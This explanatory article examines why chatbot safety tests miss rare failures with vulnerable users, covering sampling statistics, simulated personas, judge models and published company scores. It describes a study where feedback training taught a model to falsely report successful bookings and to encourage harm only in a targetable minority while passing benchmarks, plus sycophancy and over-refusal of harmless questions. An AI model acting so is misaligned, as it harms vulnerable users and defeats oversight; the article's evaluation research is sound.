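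Published results don't always allow readers to correct for this. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an earlier model. The company tried 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four cases in which a response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Those figures give a failure rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but nobody outside the company can calculate the failure rate per response because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

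The same reasoning applies to long conversations. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, basing each one on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial. A multi-turn test scores a whole conversation, so each conversation adds at most one trial, even if it runs to 200 messages.

### A larger sample from the wrong population

More trials reduce chance error only for the population the testers sample. If a failure occurs only among people with psychosis and every test user is a healthy adult, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − 0)^n = 1, however large n is. A million conversations without a failure would show only that the model fails at most about three healthy adults in a million.

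A partial mismatch between volunteers and users has a similar effect. If people with signs of psychosis or mania are ten times rarer among trial volunteers than among ordinary users, the trial needs ten times as many people to include the same number of them. The company can't correct for this afterwards unless it knows how much the volunteers differ from ordinary users.

Kaur states formally that without some assumption connecting the test population to real users, a clean test places no upper bound on the failure rate after release. She also compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of wording and meaning, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. A good score on the test prompts is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, and weaker still about use by someone in crisis.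 The difference is unsurprising because the prompts were written to imitate attackers, and it doesn't show that they are unlike real attacks.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish two reasons a test can miss a failure. Its questions may differ from those real users ask, or it may include far fewer questions than users ask. Their method addresses the second problem by extrapolating from small tests to large numbers of queries, but it assumes that the test questions are like real ones.

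### What self-driving cars have in common with chatbots

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used the same formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by people in the United States. At that rate, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

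Measuring the rate takes a much larger test than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Observing 96 failures in the running example's chatbot, at a rate of seven in a million, would take about 14 million randomly chosen users. In both fields, the test needed to measure the failure rate grows as the product gets safer.

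The size of the test needed depends on the outcome counted as well as the product. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test that counts injuries needs 3.9 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million. Chatbot testers can likewise use a smaller test by counting bad responses instead of lasting harm. If one bad response in a hundred did lasting harm, a 95% chance of observing a case of lasting harm would take 43 million random users, compared with 430,000 for a bad response.

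Other parts of the comparison hold less well. Road testing is slow and expensive, while a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once. Kalra noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars could cover the failure-free distance in six weeks. A company whose chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users could test a new model on 430,000 of them by giving it to one user in 2,800 for a week. But those would be real people, some of them in crisis. The test cars that Kalra and Paddock describe almost always carried a trained operator who could take control, and a chatbot user has no such protection.

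Chatbot failures are also harder to recognise than fatal crashes. Police and hospitals record fatal crashes, but someone has to read a chatbot's answer to judge whether it failed. In the running example, about three failures would be expected among 430,000 users. If an automated judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other users, reviewers would have to find those three among about 430 false alarms.

Finally, Kalra and Paddock could compare self-driving cars with human drivers, though they acknowledge that this benchmark is uncertain because some crashes go unreported and driving becomes safer over time. Chatbots have no comparable benchmark, because nobody has established how often friends, relatives or search engines respond badly to a person with psychosis. A tester who can prove that a chatbot's failure rate is below 1% therefore has no agreed standard for judging whether that is good enough.

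### Testing only the vulnerable group

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone, and recommended additional methods such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios. Chatbot companies can similarly run tests that consist only of conversations with vulnerable users, real or simulated.

This oversampling raises the failure rate per trial from seven in a million to 1%, so the tester needs only ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), or about 300 trials, for a 95% chance of at least one failure. The number of trials needed falls by a factor of about 1,400, which is one divided by the group's 0.07% share of users.

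| | Random users | Only people with signs of psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per trial | 7 in a million | 1% |
| Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | about 430,000 | about 300 |
| Trials to estimate the rate to within 20% | about 14 million | about 9,600 |
| People who could still be affected each week after 1,000 trials without a failure | 3.6 million | about 2,500 |

Oversampling vulnerable users is a serious answer to the complaint about sample size. Kaur, who thinks that critics of safety benchmarks go too far, finds that seven of eight public test sets are large enough to meet the 300-trial standard for a harm with a 1% failure rate, but none is large enough for a rate of one in 1,000. Oversampling turns a one-in-1,000 problem into a 1% problem, which most of these test sets are large enough to address.

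The figure of 2,500 in the table is less secure than the others, however. It is the product of 1.2 billion users, the group's 0.07% share and the 0.3% limit that remains after 1,000 clean trials, and only the limit comes from the test. If the true share were 0.14%, the number of people would double, but the test results would not reveal the mistake. Using a cautious upper limit for the share as well would compound the caution. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such limits gives a more pessimistic result than the 5% level suggests.

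Oversampling also requires the tester to know which group to choose. A random sample of 430,000 users would probably expose a failure that affects seven users in a million, whoever they are, provided that someone recognised it. But a test on people with psychosis can't find a failure that affects only people with eating disorders.

Testers often select difficult conversations as well as vulnerable users, as OpenAI did for its updated GPT-5, which makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic" (real users' conversations). Suppose a model fails in 8% of difficult conversations with vulnerable users and 0.1% of their other conversations. Its overall failure rate with these users is about 0.5% if difficult conversations make up 5% of the total, but about 4% if they make up half.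 A test made up only of difficult conversations can't show how common such conversations are, so it can't establish the overall rate.

The simulated users may also be less varied than one would expect from their number. Suppose that 1,000 test conversations come from 20 personas, with 50 conversations each and a correlation (ρ) of 0.2 between conversations from the same persona. The design effect is then 10.8, so the effective sample size is about 93. After a clean test, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%, and the corresponding number of people rises from 2,500 to roughly 27,000.

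Even that limit applies only to the simulated personas. Applying it to real people with psychosis requires evidence that they write, persist and react to the chatbot's answers much as the personas do. Running more simulated conversations does not provide that evidence.

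## Why do tests with typical users miss these failures?

Tests with typical users miss these failures because the harm a reply does often depends on who receives it. Weight-loss advice may be sound for most adults but dangerous for a teenager recovering from anorexia. A tester who reads only the reply sees nothing wrong, and a healthy test user has no reason to complain.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. A chatbot receives a general question about how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. It recommends eating less, moving more and checking one's weight regularly. It also advises people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end, after the instructions. The reply scored 5 out of 7 for safety as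 advice to the general public, but two or three points lower as advice to this girl, because tracking her weight could trigger a relapse.

### Scoring the same advice for different people

The study covers four themes in health and four in personal finance. The health themes are diet, mental health and stress, substance use and other risky habits, and family care. The finance themes are small investments, savings, debt, and large purchases such as a home. The researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts, used language models to turn the requests for advice into general questions, and kept six questions per theme. None of the questions includes information about the person asking.

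To create the users, Kempermann and colleagues recruited people with a postgraduate degree who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. They invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and described each with 14 facts, including age, income, debt, health and social network. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made each other worse, such as debt, an unstable income and little family support.

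GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated the same answers twice, once without any information about the user and again with a client's profile, so only the information and instructions given to o3 changed.

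| Domain and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

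The average score for highly vulnerable users fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", with every model in both domains. It rose slightly for users with low vulnerability. A rating made without a profile therefore slightly understates how safe a response is for people with money, health and support, and overstates it by much more for people without them.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When o3 rated with a profile, its instructions allowed it to score one point lower than the other criteria implied for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users of low vulnerability. If o3 always used this allowance, it would account for about half of the two-point drop. No human experts checked the scores. The profiles focus more on poverty, illness and isolation than on acute crisis, and only one of the eight themes is mental health. The study is good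 evidence that an evaluator needs to know who the user is, but it doesn't measure how much less safe a chatbot is for someone with psychosis.

### When users say more about themselves

Real users often explain their situation, which might solve the problem. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from a client's profile to the question. Ten professionals per theme ranked the facts by their importance for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. Which ranking the researchers used to choose the facts made no significant difference, because the two rankings shared most of their top five facts.

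Disclosure helped highly vulnerable users the most. When they disclosed the five facts that professionals considered most important, the gap between the two ratings shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from just over two points to 1.3–1.4 in health. Disclosure removed about half of the gap or more in finance and over a third in health, so the paper seems too pessimistic in calling the effect minimal. Some of the remaining gap may be random disagreement between ratings. For users of medium vulnerability who asked GPT-5 about money, the two average scores differed by only 0.14 points, but the reported gap was 0.46, which suggests that the measure counts differences in either direction.

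However, five relevant facts are a lot to expect in an opening message, especially from someone in crisis. The 100 users per theme were predicting what they would say, and people may disclose more when answering a survey calmly than when they are distressed. Some vulnerable users can't disclose the most important fact because they don't know it. A person with mania may feel better than ever, and a person with a delusion believes it is true. Someone with a delusion may still tell the chatbot about the belief, but the chatbot then has to recognise it as a symptom.

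An estimate of harm should include any harm from the diet plan given to the girl in the example, though it may seem unfair to blame the chatbot for circumstances it had no information about. She receives the same plan either way. The chatbot's lack of information does matter for deciding what to change. A developer could make the model ask a question before it gives a diet plan, or put the warning first. Either change would slightly inconvenience everyone to protect a few users, and a test with typical users would detect only the inconvenience.

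### What an average conceals

Companies usually compare models by their average results, so they can easily overlook a small group. Suppose a model's answers score 5 for 99 of every 100 users and 3 for the other, for an average of 4.98. An update then raises the score by 0.1 for each of the 99 and lowers it by 2 for the other user. The average rises by about 0.08, so a company that always releases the model with the higher average would release the update.

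Emotional use of chatbots is very uneven. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers on more than three million conversations to find emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection for the chatbot. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most cues, the majority of users even in this group showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

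An emotional cue isn't a sign of harm, and many of these people may have been well. But the group's average would describe neither the majority nor the few at the top. Phang and colleagues, a team led mostly by OpenAI researchers, conclude that researchers should study specific groups of users instead of relying on totals for the platform.

### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 scored well on average in both OpenAI's offline evaluations and the A/B test, and only a few expert testers had doubts.

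OpenAI traces the problem to several changes meant to help the model make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that the model learns to increase during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company also admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

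OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the expert testers didn't name it as a problem because some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the vague unease of a few testers, and it went with the test results. By the Sunday after the release, early use showed that the model was not behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

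Tests with vulnerable personas would probably have caught the problem if the testers had scored the right behaviour, but this is a guess because OpenAI describes no such test of the update. The update's flattery looks like excessive enthusiasm when a typical user wants an opinion on a business plan, but it is an obvious safety failure when the persona is a person with mania who has stopped sleeping and wants to put all their savings into the plan. That result would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was off.

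The persona would need the particular vulnerability that exposes the failure, though. OpenAI's existing test questions about suicide and health did not stop the release. A model can respond well to a direct question about suicide and still agree with a user's delusion, especially if the delusion emerges gradually over a long conversation.

Typical users could see this failure too, so vulnerable personas weren't the only way to find it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, reports that many people shared screenshots of ChatGPT's fawning replies. A simple sycophancy test with ordinary personas would quite possibly have been enough. In this case, OpenAI lacked a measure of sycophancy as much as it lacked vulnerable test users, who would mainly have shown how serious the problem was.

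After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This addresses the decision to overrule the testers. The company also planned to let users who want to give feedback test some releases early. That may help with general faults such as flattery, but the volunteers are probably not the people most likely to be in crisis. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

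### Models that treat a few users differently

The GPT-4o update flattered everyone, but a failure is much harder to find if the model behaves badly only with vulnerable users. Even an evaluator who knows exactly what to look for will find nothing wrong in its conversations with typical users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training can produce such a model.

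The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already received safety training. In each round, it talked to a second model, which played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the first model to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up and less of what had earned a thumbs-down. In one of the four kinds of conversation they used, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

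The experiment most relevant to vulnerable users involved therapy-like conversations in which simulated users described a temptation such as drug use, theft or violence. At first, every user rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to give it. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic by giving this trait to only 2% of users, whom they called "gameable" because a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. The other 98% rewarded sound advice.

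The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable 2% of users while giving appropriate advice to everyone else. In the main experiment, it could recognise gameable users from a short description suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the description did not suggest either trait. Training rewards the model for whatever earns each user's approval, so any clue that separates the groups can be enough for it to learn to treat them differently.

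Standard tests didn't reveal how training had changed the models. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on their models before and after training. Even when all users were gameable, the trained models often scored no worse than the original. When only 2% were gameable, the difference disappeared. The benchmark questions contained nothing to suggest a gameable user, so the models answered them as they would for any other user.

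Attempts to repair the models had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the models' benchmark results but left them about as harmful in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases, but in the booking task the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead began talking users out of booking.

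Testers could have found the problem in the therapy conversations by using a suitable persona. Another language model could easily recognise the harmful replies if it saw conversations like those in training, including some with gameable users. But the persona has to give the chatbot the same clues that real vulnerable users give. Without those clues, the tester would receive the good advice meant for the majority.

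This early experiment used small models and only simulated users. Williams and colleagues explain that a study with real people would have been expensive and might have been unethical. They also found a rise in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the basic effect is not limited to Llama. They saw little sign that targeting weakened as gameable users became rarer. But 2% is still almost thirty times the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and a model has fewer examples to learn from when the group is smaller.

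Later evidence from real products supports part of the argument. The GPT-4o episode suggests that training on user approval can reward harmful agreement, as do the above-average ratings that Claude's users gave to conversations that may have distorted their view of reality. Neither shows that a released chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable people. For now, that behavior is better treated as something shown to be possible than as an explanation of any known case.

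### Who takes part in human trials

Simulations cannot settle how real people would react to a chatbot, but trials with real people tend to leave out the vulnerable users who matter most here. In the United States, federal research rules generally require a parent's permission before a minor can take part, and the child's own agreement where possible. They also call for additional safeguards for people with impaired decision-making. Research with these groups is possible, but recruiting only healthy adults is faster and cheaper.

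*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known example, a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a text version of ChatGPT or to one of two voice versions, one more expressive than the other. They also varied whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

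All participants came from an American online research panel, were over 18 and spoke fluent English. The published criteria excluded minors but not people with a mental illness or people in crisis. Participants received information about mental health support in the consent form and at the end of each survey.

People in crisis could still drop out of the results because the other criteria required participants to keep up with the study. Fang and colleagues removed participants who missed the daily task three days in a row within a week, wrote fewer than ten messages per session on average, or took more than 72 hours to complete a weekly survey. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial. People have many ordinary reasons to abandon a month of daily tasks that pays $100, but becoming manic or suicidal partway through would be another. If people in crisis left more often than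 others, the final results would make the chatbot look safer than it was.

The 981 who remained look like a fairly settled group. Their average age was about 40, and almost half worked full-time. After the first week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale. They used the chatbot for a little over five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. At OpenAI's published rates, a group of this size would contain only one or two people with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and perhaps nobody with signs of psychosis or mania.

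Within this group, people who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end of the trial, and the increase in dependence was clearest among the heaviest users. This is only an association, since participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum. Still, it suggests that the average result is a poor guide to the people at the extremes, even among volunteers well enough to finish.

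Researchers could deliberately recruit vulnerable people, as clinicians do when they run trials with suicidal patients under close supervision and with an emergency plan. But researchers could not ethically assign a suicidal person to a chatbot they expected to give harmful replies, and they would have to intervene if a conversation became dangerous. The trial would then measure how a chatbot performs with a clinician standing by, while many people in crisis use one alone.

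A company's A/B test draws on the product's actual users, so a large enough test will include people in crisis and probably some minors. However, most of them don't know they are in an experiment, and the company usually measures whether they liked the replies. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and agree to take part. That would make the tests more ethical, but it would again limit the sample to people who volunteer.

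## Can simulated vulnerable users fill the gap?

Simulated vulnerable users can fill part of the gap. They let testers compare chatbots under the same conditions and look for failures that a healthy volunteer would never encounter, without exposing anyone in crisis to a harmful reply. But they don't show how often a chatbot fails real people, because a language model writes the user's half of the conversation, usually with instructions to make the chatbot fail.

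### How a simulated conversation works

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* presents SIM-VAIL, which uses three models for each conversation. One plays the user, another is the chatbot being tested, and a third, the judge, scores the chatbot's behaviour from the transcript.

Every simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also has one of six intents: to have a belief confirmed, to get reassurance that lets them avoid something they fear, to become close to the chatbot, to play down symptoms, to get permission or help for a risky action, or to romanticise an extreme state of mind. This gives 30 profiles. Each profile was used in three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and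 Meta, for a total of 810 conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Three psychiatrists helped write its instructions, which were to stay in character while planning messages likely to produce a safety failure. It could not ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so a failure had to come from the way the chatbot handled the person. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user decided that the chatbot had failed.

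The judge scored concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for OCD. They also rose as conversations went on, most steeply for psychosis and mania. A test of single messages could not have detected this rise. Scores fell when the researchers replaced the vulnerable users with their healthy adult.

Part of the rise over time may come from the simulated user, which plans how to make the chatbot fail and can press harder with each message. One of the paper's experiments suggests that this pressure strongly affects the chatbot's replies. The researchers took the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more, rewrote the user's preceding message in calmer terms and let the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning. A real person with mania may be just as insistent, but they aren't trying to make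 the chatbot fail.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Scores over the next five exchanges were about 0.4 points lower than in an unchanged copy of the same conversation. The effect is small, but it suggests that one bad reply makes later ones somewhat more likely.

Newer chatbots generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.02, in a test where it also played the user and an Anthropic model was the judge. To check for favouritism, the researchers repeated its test with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9, still well below the next best chatbot's 3.02, although the 3.02 came from the original set-up. Sonnet 4.5 probably deserves first place, but its score depends on which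 models run the test.

### How far the judge agrees with doctors

To check the judge, 27 doctors in Britain and the United States rated a sample of 375 exchanges without seeing its scores. The correlation between the judge's score and a doctor's rating was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Two doctors rating the same exchange agreed less, with a correlation of 0.41.

Random variation in individual ratings could explain why doctors agree more with a model than with each other. Suppose that each rating combines a view that doctors share with random variation of the doctor's own. Two doctors' ratings then both contain random variation, which lowers the correlation between them. Under this assumption, even a judge that matched the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.41 = 0.64 with a single doctor. SIM-VAIL's judge reached 0.49, which implies a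 correlation of about 0.77 with the shared view (0.49 ÷ 0.64). A single doctor's correlation with that view would be 0.64, so the judge may well be a better guide to it than any one doctor.

This is evidence that the judge puts replies in roughly the right order. It doesn't show how many replies fail, because the researchers adjusted for how strict each doctor was overall before calculating the correlations. A judge could rank every reply correctly and still draw the line between safe and harmful in the wrong place, and the failure rate depends on that line.

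The doctors' shared view may also differ from a psychiatrist's. Of the ten who gave a specialty, six were general practitioners, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist. A psychiatrist on the research team scored a third of the conversations and agreed more closely with the judge, but had helped to write the user profiles. When the researchers tried four of the tested chatbots as judges, the chatbots showed some bias too, scoring replies from their own model more leniently than the other judges did.

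### Companion apps and general chatbots in a suicidal crisis

SIM-VAIL tested chatbots through a programming interface (API), without the standing instructions, filters and memory that a company may add to its product. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* instead tested the public versions. Its six personas were a teenage boy, a teenage girl, a young man, a young woman, a middle-aged man and an older widow, all from Singapore. Each persona had two versions, one having suicidal thoughts and one planning suicide. Each version talked ten times with each of eight chatbots or companion characters, for a total of 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each.

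Google's Gemma 3 simulated the users, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as endorsing a harmful belief, discouraging human contact or helping to advance a plan. Each instance counted as one red flag, and one of the study's four main measures was the share of conversations with five or more red flags.

| Chatbot or character | Conversations with five or more red flags |
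|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain. Each percentage comes from 120 conversations, and if GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were equally safe, a difference as large as theirs would appear about one time in eight. Results for a single persona are even less certain, since ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of 74%.

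The results also depend on the threshold. If every conversation with at least one red flag counts, Claude Sonnet 5's rate rises from 10% to 46.7% and GPT-5.5's from 16.7% to 48.3%. Neither threshold measures severity. A conversation with one reply that helps someone prepare a suicide attempt might get a single flag and stay below the higher threshold, while one with five mild deflections would be above it.

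Chatbots that recognised a crisis did not always reply safely. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but its replies still raised five or more red flags in most of them. As the danger became more explicit, from suicidal thoughts to planning, the share of conversations with that many red flags fell from 23.3% to 10% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. A test that used only explicit statements would therefore make GPT-5.5 look safer than it is, and one that used only vague hints would do the same for Grok.

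Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but the paper reports no comparison of GPT-5.4's labels with human ones. Only four of the six experts accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most on companion apps between the two stages, from about 2 to almost 6 instances per conversation. The researchers revised their definitions after the experts' feedback.

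McBain and colleagues at RAND (2025) used a simpler test without personas. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and compared the answers with the level of risk assigned to each question. According to the summary in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), the chatbots were largely consistent on questions of very high and very low risk but varied on those in between. ChatGPT and Claude sometimes directly answered questions about the lethality of different methods. Gemini often declined even harmless factual questions, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year.

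Repeating each question 100 times provides little information about how a chatbot would answer other questions. If it always answered a given question the same way, the 3,000 answers would provide only as much information as 30 trials. By the rule of three, a perfect score would then be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10% on similar questions.

### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI publishes its test results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Its Production Benchmarks consist of difficult conversations based on real ones. The model writes the next reply in each conversation, and an automated grader checks whether that reply breaks OpenAI's policies.

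OpenAI builds these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes improvements look larger than they would on a random sample. In October 2025 it reported that acceptable replies in its new mental health test had risen from 27% with the August version of GPT-5 to 93% with the October version, a 90% fall in failures. The August version would probably have scored much better on a random sample. When clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, they found 39% to 52% fewer bad responses, Platformer reported. The clinicians used a different baseline, so the two results don't contradict each other, but theirs shows a smaller improvement.

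OpenAI has since added what it calls dynamic benchmarks, in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies over a long conversation. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, reported that 99.9% of the model's messages complied with policy in the mental health test, 96.3% in the emotional reliance test and 91.3% in the self-harm test. OpenAI gives results for newer models in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, and in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions that ChatGPT received in August.

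| Model | Card | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | August | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | August | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

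The table lists two self-harm scores for GPT-5.5 Instant, 91.3% in May and 83.9% in August. If both are for the same version of the model, as the labels suggest, its apparent failure rate almost doubled without any change to the model. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test data change over time, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

Comparisons within a card are more reliable because the models face the same test. In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the self-harm policy in 9.9% of its messages, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression, though it saw no matching increase in its online experiments. Simulated users are probably most useful for detecting changes like this.

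OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September and claims that it responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from real use. The claim covers harmful requests in general, so it doesn't show whether Astra reversed the regression on self-harm.

### Anthropic's scores

Anthropic tested its late-2025 models on suicide and self-harm in three ways. In the simplest test, the model answers a single message that signals clear risk. Multi-turn tests check how it behaves over a longer conversation, including whether it asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing. The third test gives the model the first part of a real conversation that a user shared as feedback, and the model continues from there. Older Claude models had handled some of these conversations badly.

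| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models are within 1.5 percentage points of each other on single messages but 30 points apart on whole conversations, so a company that tested only single messages would have missed most of the difference between its models.

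The third test uses real people's words, so in that respect it is the most realistic of the three. However, a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already, so a conversation that has gone wrong is unusually hard to correct. Anthropic points out that the result doesn't measure how likely Claude is to respond well from the beginning. The users also chose to share these conversations, and people who send feedback may differ from those who don't.

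Results for sycophancy and delusions depend even more on the method, so a single test could mislead. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. But when continuing older real conversations that might have involved sycophancy, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes the low rates to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, and says that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive.

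Newer models have not improved on every measure. Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both from June 2026, responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It says that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai largely fixed these regressions. The late-2025 tests left out the system prompt to show the model's underlying tendencies. This is sensible when developing a model, but it means the scores describe a slightly different, and possibly worse, system than the one people use on Claude's website. Other companies can build products on the same model with a different prompt or none, and the improved prompt won't protect their users.

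### Why 91.3% of messages is not 91.3% of conversations

Anthropic scores whole scenarios in its multi-turn tests, while OpenAI scores messages in its dynamic benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Instant's 91.3% on self-harm therefore doesn't show that it is safer than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 86%.

Someone in crisis usually receives several replies, and a single bad one may be enough to do harm. Suppose that each conversation contains ten replies and that each reply has an independent 91.3% chance of complying with policy. The chance that all ten comply is:

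0.913^10 ≈ 0.40

Only 40% of conversations would be free of violations. For the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, at 90.1%, the same calculation gives about 35%.

It is doubtful, though, that replies in the same conversation are independent. A model that has accepted a user's hopeless view of their life in one reply is probably more likely to accept it in the next, while another conversation may never approach the subject. Without assuming independence, the same score per message is compatible with a failure rate per conversation anywhere from about 9% to 87%. Among 100 conversations of ten replies each, 8.7% of the 1,000 replies, or 87, would break policy. If no conversation had more than one of them, 87 conversations would contain a violation. If every reply in a bad conversation failed, only about nine would.

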